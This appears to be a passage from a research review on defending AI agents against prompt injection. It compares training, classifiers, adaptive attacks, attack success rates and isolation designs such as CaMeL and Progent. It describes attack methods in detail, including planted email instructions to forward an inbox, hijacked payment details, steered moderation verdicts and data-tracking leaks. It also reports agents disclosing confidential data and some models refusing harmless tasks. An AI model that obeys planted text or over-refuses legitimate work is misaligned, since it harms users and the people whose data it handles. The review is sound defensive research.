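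Xiao also forged the trust label on the false notice. This made little difference in the analysis tasks, because the agents compared the notice with the official records. In the publishing tasks, Gemini's refusals rose from 25% to 38%. When Xiao changed the official records as well, the agents stopped in 93% to 100% of the analysis tasks. This was the correct response, since the records now showed a real restriction. The remedy therefore depends on records that the attacker can't alter and on correctly assigned labels, which Xiao supplied in the experiment.

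An agent that learns to discount warnings from untrusted sources might also overlook a real danger. To test this, Xiao put confidential personal data into seven publishing tasks, with a note from an untrusted source pointing it out. With the original prompt, DeepSeek disclosed the data in three tasks, GPT-5.4 in two and Gemini in four. With checking, DeepSeek disclosed it in two, GPT-5.4 in three and Gemini in one. Checking did not prevent disclosure, and the samples are too small to show whether it makes disclosure more or less likely.

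The wording of a genuine restriction could matter too. Xiao described the same legal hold in two ways, once as an emphatic prohibition and once as plain facts about a court case and the document's retention status. In seven analysis tasks, DeepSeek stopped every time for the prohibition and never for the facts. The other two models also stopped more often for the prohibition, but the difference was not statistically significant, and DeepSeek showed no difference in the publishing tasks. The prohibition also told the agent outright what not to do, whereas the agent had to infer this from the facts. If the pattern holds more widely, an attacker's emphatic false warning could stop an agent that would continue despite a real restriction stated plainly.

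## How much protection do training and filters give?

Developers protect agents from planted text mainly by training the model to ignore it and by adding classifiers, separate models that look for attacks in what the agent reads or is about to do. Both make attacks succeed less often, but it is hard to say by how much, because published success rates for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, range from zero to almost 80% depending on the test.

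### Training a model to rank its sources

A model has to learn to act on the role labels in a prompt, such as system, user and tool. In instruction-hierarchy training, which OpenAI used on GPT-4o mini in 2024, the developer collects examples in which a lower-ranking source contradicts a higher-ranking one and trains the model to follow the higher one. Tool results rank lowest. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the whole inbox, the model should ignore the order and summarize the email as usual.

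He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe two ways to teach this. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer runs the agent on a clean email and records what it does, then inserts an attack into the email and trains the model to take the recorded actions anyway. In reinforcement learning, the agent works through the contaminated email by itself and a program scores the whole run:

reward = U × (1 − A)

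U is 1 if the agent finished the user's task and 0 if not, and A is 1 if it carried out the attacker's task and 0 if not. The agent earns the reward only when U is 1 and A is 0. An agent that quits at the first suspicious sentence and one that obeys the attacker both get nothing, so the score doesn't indicate which mistake to correct. Quitting is a likely mistake because a model can deal with a malicious user by refusing, but with an injection it has to ignore one sentence and keep using the text around it.

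This training covers orders, so it helps less against text that contains none, such as the malicious tool listings in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

### Filters before and after the model

An input classifier reads a web page or tool result before the agent does and estimates how likely it is to contain a planted instruction. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software removes the text or warns the user. An output classifier reads the model's reply or tool call and can block it before it takes effect.

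Google combines training and filters in what it calls a layered defence. It trained Gemini 2.5 to resist malicious instructions, added models that detect them, and put further safeguards in the surrounding system. If a model followed 5% of malicious instructions and a filter missed 10%, only 0.5% would get through both, provided the two failed independently. The share would probably be higher in practice, because a malicious instruction that reads like a normal request is hard for both to recognise.

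Filters also raise false alarms, and these add up because most of what an agent reads is harmless. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless documents. Out of 10,000 documents, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and, most likely, the one attack. An agent that reads 50 documents per task would get at least one false alarm in about 40% of tasks. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

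A correct alarm can also do harm. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards the email it flags, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026). The user then loses the rest of the email, and an attacker who only wanted to keep that information from the agent has succeeded.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. Those safeguards target misuse in areas such as cybersecurity rather than injections, so the figure is only a rough guide to injection filters. Training can also make models refuse harmless requests. On cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

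### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed set of prewritten attacks against it. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and tailors the attack to it, often rewriting the attack after every failure. One common method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses one model to write variations of an attack and another to score how close each came to succeeding. TAP then drops the weak variations and develops the rest.

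The two kinds of test can give very different results. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, re-examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the original tests had found success rates close to zero for the attacks their inventors tried. The paper's attackers instead tuned general search methods, including reinforcement learning and human effort, to each defence, as a determined opponent would, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

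*PISmith* (2026) gives a similar example with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Fixed attacks never succeeded against it, while an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning reached a 95% success rate. Part of such a gap can come from extra tries, because the paper scores trained attackers on both one try and ten, but fixed attacks on only one.

Wang and colleagues reviewed the field up to October 2025 and found that researchers still tested defences mainly on fixed, handwritten templates, even though 14 of 37 attack papers used automated optimisation. Wang's group also tested eight defences, and none combined strong, explainable security with usefulness and speed. The text filters were fast but gave no robust protection against more sophisticated attacks.

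OpenAI says its latest models score too well on the common robustness tests for the results to distinguish between them. It therefore trained GPT-Red, a model that invents attacks, sends them and revises them according to the response. OpenAI's earlier models proved "highly vulnerable" to GPT-Red's attacks, which the company used to train GPT-5.6.

The measured success rate of an adaptive attack depends on how hard the attacker tried. SecurityWeek reported that the success rate of the TAP attack in one email scenario fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5, both now old models. The drop is solid evidence of improvement, since the attack was the same. But a stronger search or a larger budget might have succeeded more often, so the result doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 would have resisted nearly half of all attacks.

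### One attempt or many

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could truthfully report either 1% or 63% as the attack success rate for the same model, depending on whether it counts one attempt or 100.

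Real attempts are not independent, as shown by the Claude Opus 4.6 results that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 98% of the time in a series of 20, and almost certainly in a series of 200. In the tests, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards.

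The most likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks on 100 tasks have an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every task has that rate, about 63 of them will be broken within 100 attempts each. If two tasks have a rate of 50% and the other 98 cannot be broken, the average is still 1%, but only those two will be broken. For a given average, uneven rates always make repeated attempts succeed on fewer tasks than the formula predicts.

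A formula with constant p leaves out learning by the attacker, who may study each failure and do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Repeated attempts also attract attention. Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which people emailed an OpenClaw assistant running on Opus 4.6 and tried to make it leak a secret. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts, but the volume of messages had got a Google account suspended.

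If those 6,000 emails had been independent and equally good, a success rate above 0.05% would probably have produced at least one success. But the assistant was specifically instructed never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data out because of something in an email. When the same model operated a screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, while in a constrained coding environment it resisted all 200 attempts. A success rate measured in one setting, with particular tools and instructions, is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will do in another.

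### When more training attacks don't help

Developers increasingly generate their training attacks automatically. They run an attacking model against the agent, keep every attack that works, and retrain the agent on the collection. He et al. tested whether a larger collection makes the agent safer by running two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks.

Against Qwen3-4B, a small model, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each set of attacks, then tested both retrained models with three attacks not used in training: a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting, TAP, and a genetic search that creates new attacks from earlier ones. The last two had about 250 attempts at each task. The researchers counted how many of 40 AgentDojo tasks the most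 successful of the three attacks broke.

They repeated all this with Llama 3.1 8B and with both training methods. The table gives task counts converted from their percentages. The last two columns show how many of 97 ordinary tasks the retrained agents completed with no attack. Before retraining, Qwen completed 60 and Llama 39.

| Model and training | Hijacked, RL-Hammer data (of 40) | Hijacked, PISmith data (of 40) | Ordinary tasks, RL-Hammer data (of 97) | Ordinary tasks, PISmith data (of 97) |
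|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 53 | 59 |
| Qwen, supervised | 6 | 5 | 48 | 52 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 29 | 25 |
| Llama, supervised | 6 | 8 | 15 | 16 |

In three of the four rows, the agent trained on more attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on fewer. Zorz points out that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the original Qwen model, so both retrained versions were still harder to hijack than the original.

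He and colleagues blame repetition. Once an attacking model discovers a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by using that trick everywhere. Both tools include a bonus for variety, but it measures only differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could earn its bonus by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist little besides that trick.

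To check, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack in a tool's collection worked, and reduced these descriptions to a short dictionary of strategies. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary accounted for attacks from outside the collection. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its rating should keep rising as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's rating stopped improving, or fell, after the first two of nine rounds.

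This is good evidence that the collections were repetitive, but weaker evidence that repetition made the agents less safe. Three of the four differences in the table amount to only one or two tasks. In the fourth, 19 against 11, the agent with fewer hijacks also completed fewer ordinary tasks (53 against 59), so some of its safety may have come from doing less. Repetition could also explain why an agent might learn no more from 7,132 attacks than from 4,282, but it less easily explains why the agent would learn less.

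After supervised training, Llama was hijacked 6 to 8 times, among the lowest counts in the table, but it finished only 15 or 16 ordinary tasks, down from 39. Judged by attack success rate alone, supervised training would look like one of the better defences.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives the attacking model extra reward for a working attack that the dictionary can't explain. It then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, and adds feedback on individual tokens to the score for the whole run. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models. Adaptive attacks still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, across three models. The retrained Qwen completed 63 ordinary tasks, three more than the original, so the training need not make an agent less useful.

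### Figures for recent models

Developers report resistance to injection in their system cards, but they measure it in different ways. The next table shows results from 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 come from a second report by VentureBeat, and those for Claude Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read the 319-page card. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's results as the share of attacks resisted, so the table converts them to the share that succeeded.

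| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser, per attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser, per attempt, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

The added safeguards gave Opus 4.8 most of its protection in the browser, cutting the attack success rate by a factor of about 60. With the safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. A company that builds its own agent on the model without equivalent safeguards should expect a success rate closer to the one measured without them.

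Fable 5's rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8 on the same coding test. If the 0.41% is a rate per attempt, as it appears to be, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success, although uneven difficulty would probably lower that. Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by Gray Swan.

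The gap between GPT-6 Sol's two scores matters more for agents than either score. Text from outsiders got through almost 300 times as often as direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in the previous generation. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking GPT-6 Sol against Fable 5, however, because the two companies test differently. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported resistance only to known attacks made through connectors, which link the model to outside services, while Anthropic's coding test used attackers that adapt.

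None of these results covers the current flagships, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, and newer models are not always more resistant. For example, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in GPT-6.2 and adjusted what the model refuses, though jailbreaks are a different kind of attack.

### Are falling success rates enough?

One can reasonably argue that models are improving fast enough. On Anthropic's browser test, the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections, according to The Hacker News. Willison, a long-standing critic of weak defences, thinks the labs' training appears to have made these attacks much harder. Ordinary computer security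 also works largely by making attacks difficult, and few people expect a spam filter to be perfect.

The argument against relying on these defences is that attackers choose where and how often to attack, so a defence that works only most of the time isn't enough. Opus 4.6's perfect record in one coding environment doesn't show that an agent that uses a screen is safe. Attackers also change their methods. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people, so a filter has no telltale string to find. OpenAI itself calls robustness to such attacks "a hard, open problem", and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is not something "you 'solve' and move on".

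The second view is stronger where a single successful attack would do serious harm. If each independent attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 139 attempts. Cutting the rate tenfold raises that to about 1,386, which is still a small number of emails. That risk may be tolerable if the agent can only sort newsletters. If it can transfer money, a single success could be ruinous, and neither training nor a filter limits how much the user loses once an attack succeeds.

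## Can the software around the model guarantee an agent's integrity?

Software can guarantee parts of an agent's integrity even when an attack fools the model. It can ensure that a stranger's text never adds an action to the agent's plan, and that certain data never reaches certain recipients. But these guarantees usually reduce the number of tasks the agent can complete, and they do not ensure that its judgments are sound.

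### One request through CaMeL

In 2023 Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which splits an agent between two models. A privileged model decides which tools to call but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads that data but has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a system that builds on this pattern.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the example of a user who wants a summary of all job applicants sent to Julie on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One entry in the applicant database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. A single CaMeL agent would handle the request like this:

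1. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short Python program. The program queries the database, has the quarantined model summarise the records, and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the query and stores the records in a variable. The privileged model never sees them.
3. The quarantined model reads the records, including the planted instruction, and returns a summary. The instruction may distort the summary, but it can't cause an email to go out, because this model has no tools and the program has no email step.
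4. Before sending the Slack message, the interpreter checks it against a policy. Every value has a label that records where it came from and who may read it, and the summary inherits the labels of the records. If Julie may not see applicants' data, the interpreter blocks the message.

The policy check is necessary because an attacker can still change the data that goes into a correctly chosen tool call, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The plan is correct, but anyone who can edit the website can choose which account receives the money. A policy requiring account numbers to come from a trusted source would prevent the theft, but it would also block the payment the user wanted.

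### When agents pass work to each other

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the Slack request among three GPT-5.2 agents: a coordinator, an agent with database access, and a messaging agent that could send Slack messages and emails. The coordinator included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added an email step to the plan.

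Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains anything derived from a tool's output. They tested both versions on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, with 949 attacked runs per model for each version. The table shows the results for CaMeL without data policies.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, no CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
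|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. Most of that drop came from two old models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without these defenses, so they had no measurable benefit for it in this test, but they lowered its task completion rate by 13 to 21 percentage points.

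The argument for accepting that loss is that these attacks were fixed. A determined attacker might find wording that does work on GPT-5.5, whereas CaMeL's protection of the plan does not depend on the wording. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested defences on a small Llama model. Reworded attacks got past SecAlign, a trained defence, but none of 210 attempts succeeded against CaMeL-style isolation. The agent still summarised nine of ten clean pages adequately, but this was an easy case because its plan did not depend on the pages' contents.

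Peters-Gill and colleagues call the performance loss from multi-CaMeL modest for the strongest models, which seems generous. On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost only 8 points but Fable 5 lost about 20. Fable 5's scores in the table are also hard to interpret because it refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks left after the researchers excluded those refusals, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

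Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to write the whole plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program. In some runs, one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, which the rest of the program used without detecting the mismatch.

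### The cost of checking where data goes

Data policies reduce the number of completed tasks further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. Without policies, CaMeL completed 67% of the runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. Policies lowered both figures to 37.5%. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without policies and in none of 588 with them.

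Two of those five successes exposed a loophole in the dual-LLM pattern. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that would run whichever tool the file named, which gave control of the plan back to whoever had written the file.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in how CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a variable starts as "true", and the program changes it to "false" only if an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if that change happens. Otherwise the variable stays public, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. The loop that restarts failed programs is a separate leak, because an attacker could learn a little from each failure.

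To close such leaks, they built Randori, an agent that runs on an interpreter whose security properties they proved in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs. With data tracking always on, Randori completed 75% of ordinary runs with GPT-5.2, about as many as CaMeL without policies. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models.

Randori avoids most of the loss in completed runs by letting the plan "endorse" certain untrusted data, or treat it as trusted for a stated purpose. The model chooses what to endorse before it reads anything from outside. Without this option, the share of completed runs fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5.

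Both successful attacks used endorsed data. The user told the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The software could verify that the payment details came from the file, but not that they were genuine. Garby and colleagues note that three other systems, including CaMeL, had trouble with similar cases, and suggest that this is a limit of the whole approach.

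### Rules for each tool call

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), checks each tool call before it runs, without changing the agent's design. It applies the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. A language model writes the rules for each task, and ordinary software enforces them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the rules allow only a search for Alice's email. One task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the rule-writing model proposes permissions to read email and post to Slack. Another program, called an SMT solver, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. If they do, someone has to approve the change, but Progent applies stricter rules automatically. If a planted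 instruction later makes the agent try to forward the inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows it.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. The agents completed nearly as many tasks on both benchmarks as they did without it. In these tests, the software automatically approved every new permission to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval offered little protection. The low rates therefore mainly show that GPT-4o wrote good rules for these attacks. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones.

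Task Shield, by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, asks whether an action serves the user's goals instead of whether it is on a list of permitted actions. A language model extracts the instructions from each message and scores how much each one contributes to each of the user's goals. The total for an instruction e is

C(e) = Σ c(e, t)

where t runs over the user's goals and each score c is between 0 and 1. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high, while forwarding the inbox should score zero. When the total is zero, Task Shield warns the agent and blocks any tool call involved.

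On AgentDojo, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o from 47.69% to 2.07%. The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks also rose slightly, from 69.07% to 73.20%. But Task Shield offers no guarantee, because its checker is a language model. It blocks only instructions whose total score for helping the user's task is zero, so an attacker may only need to convince the checker that an action would help a little.

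### Confining third-party tools

CaMeL, Progent and Task Shield all assume that a tool does what its documentation describes. To limit the damage from a malicious tool, an operator can run it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files it can open and which servers it can contact.

Qu and colleagues describe several systems that restrict what OpenClaw can access. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox and restricts its network connections. IronClaw runs each untrusted tool in its own container, lets it contact only approved addresses, and keeps passwords outside the container. An image generator confined like this could not read the user's SSH key. But an email tool needs access to the inbox and a connection to its provider's server, so a sandbox can't stop it from sending the provider extra copies of messages.

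Sandboxes can also fail. The security company Snyk found cases where OpenClaw did not enforce limits that users had set. Scans before installation can miss code that is disguised or runs only under certain conditions. Qu and colleagues suggest running tools in a monitored test environment and comparing their behaviour with their documentation. These tests could miss a tool that behaves well until its publisher changes it, as the publisher of the affiliate-link skill on ClawHub could have done.

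### Rejecting unverified content

Software can also withhold content from the model unless it comes from a verified source. Leong estimated how much this might help in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), using 37 models and 41,455 responses. The figures here come from the corrected version published in October, which withdrew several claims made in the August original.

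Each model received a prewritten conversation in which planted text told it to delete files. In half of the conditions, Leong replaced the unverified content with a notice that verification had failed. On average, the models tried to delete the files in 45.2% of responses with the planted text and 2.5% with the notice. The rate fell from 65.1% to 4.8% for OpenAI's models and from 43.7% to zero for Google's. Anthropic's models never tried to delete anything, with or without the notice, but Leong did not check whether they would carry out a legitimate deletion in the same setting.

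The evidence is narrower than the large number of responses suggests, because they came from only 44 different prompts. Leong also removed the content by hand, so the experiment assumes that a real system would identify it correctly. An attack would be expected to fail if the model never sees it. The remaining 2.5% includes a scenario in which GPT-4.1-mini tried to delete the files every time even without the attacker's text, after a general request to proceed with scheduled maintenance. Some of the deletions when that text was present may therefore have had little to do with the attack.

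Leong tested working software in a smaller experiment with 1,350 trials. Legitimate sources attached a cryptographic tag to each record, and the software rejected all 750 records with a missing, forged or expired tag or other signs of tampering. A separate check allowed deletions only within one folder and blocked all 83 attempts to delete files elsewhere. In 34 of these attempts, the agent used a link inside the permitted folder that led outside it, which a simpler check of the file path would have missed.

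The software was much less useful when a trusted program had tagged the attacker's text and the text asked for a deletion inside the permitted folder. The agent deleted files in 31 of 42 such trials. The source was verified and the action was allowed, so the software had no basis for blocking the deletion.

### Which properties each defence covers

Qu and colleagues rated 11 defences on the four integrity properties, based on how each system is designed rather than on new experiments. "Guaranteed" means the defence provably enforces the property, and "partial" means it helps but an attacker could get around it.

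| Defence | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor and PIA-Detection (injection filters) | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| Task Shield | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Partial | Guaranteed for what its rules specify | None | None |
| DRIFT (a fixed plan with a model checking deviations) | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| CaMeL | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | None | None |
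| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R (checks on actions and add-ons) | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw, SeClaw and SecureClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The two ratings of "guaranteed" for CaMeL now look too high. Garby and colleagues found leaks in its data tracking and note that nobody has proved the system sound, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that its protection of instructions can fail between agents. An operator could combine CaMeL with a sandbox to get strong protection for instructions and data flow and some protection against malicious tools, but this would not protect the agent's judgment.

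Suppose a CaMeL agent reviews a paper for a conference. Its program opens the paper, gets a score from the quarantined model and enters the score in a form. If self-praise in the paper raises the score from 5 to 8, the agent still makes the same tool calls in the same order, and the score still goes to the right place. Similarly, if planted praise sways a shopping agent's choice, the agent still buys one product from a permitted shop, as the user asked.

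A moderation agent's program might publish a post if the quarantined model answers "safe" and remove it otherwise. An attacker who gets a false "safe" verdict has only chosen between two branches already in the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and their definition of a secure plan allows it.

A stricter rule would not solve the problem. Garby and colleagues prove that, without endorsements, untrusted data cannot influence the actions their policies protect. If publishing were one of those actions, the moderator could not use a post's content to decide whether to publish it, so it could not do its job. The operator would have to endorse the verdict, and the guarantee would then no longer cover the verdict. Judgment integrity requires the relevant parts of a post to affect the decision and the irrelevant parts not to, but a label that records where the text came from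 can't distinguish between them.

Qu and colleagues published their comparison in May 2026. Later results from Peters-Gill and colleagues and from Leong, and the July version of Garby and colleagues' paper, improve or clarify the protection of instructions and data but do not close this gap. Other work narrows it in particular cases. Lu and colleagues' extra training made small moderation models much more resistant to false feedback of a familiar kind, though without a guarantee. Software can guarantee that text it removes won't affect the agent's decision. For example, sales copy that a registry hides from the agent cannot affect which tool the agent picks. This works when a few fixed fields contain everything relevant, which is rarely true of a research paper or a social media post.

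### Asking a person

An operator can have a person approve an agent's actions, which adds judgment that the software lacks. Approving every tool call would take so much effort that the agent would be of little use, so the software has to select the calls that need attention. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's rule changes added permissions and therefore needed approval. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every added permission, no attack succeeded.

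A user who answers permission requests all day may be less careful than a reviewer in an experiment. Shi, He and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can allow harmful actions if users approve the wrong permissions or describe their task ambiguously. Even a careful user needs the right information, which is missing when an impostor tool has copied a genuine tool's description.

Human approval of an agent's actions is least useful when the agent's judgment has been biased. Someone who sees only the product the agent wants to buy can check the price and the seller, but can't tell whether planted praise led the agent to pass over a better one. To find out, they would have to compare the products themselves, which is the work they had given the agent. Approval is more practical for actions that are rare and easy to check, such as a payment to a new account.
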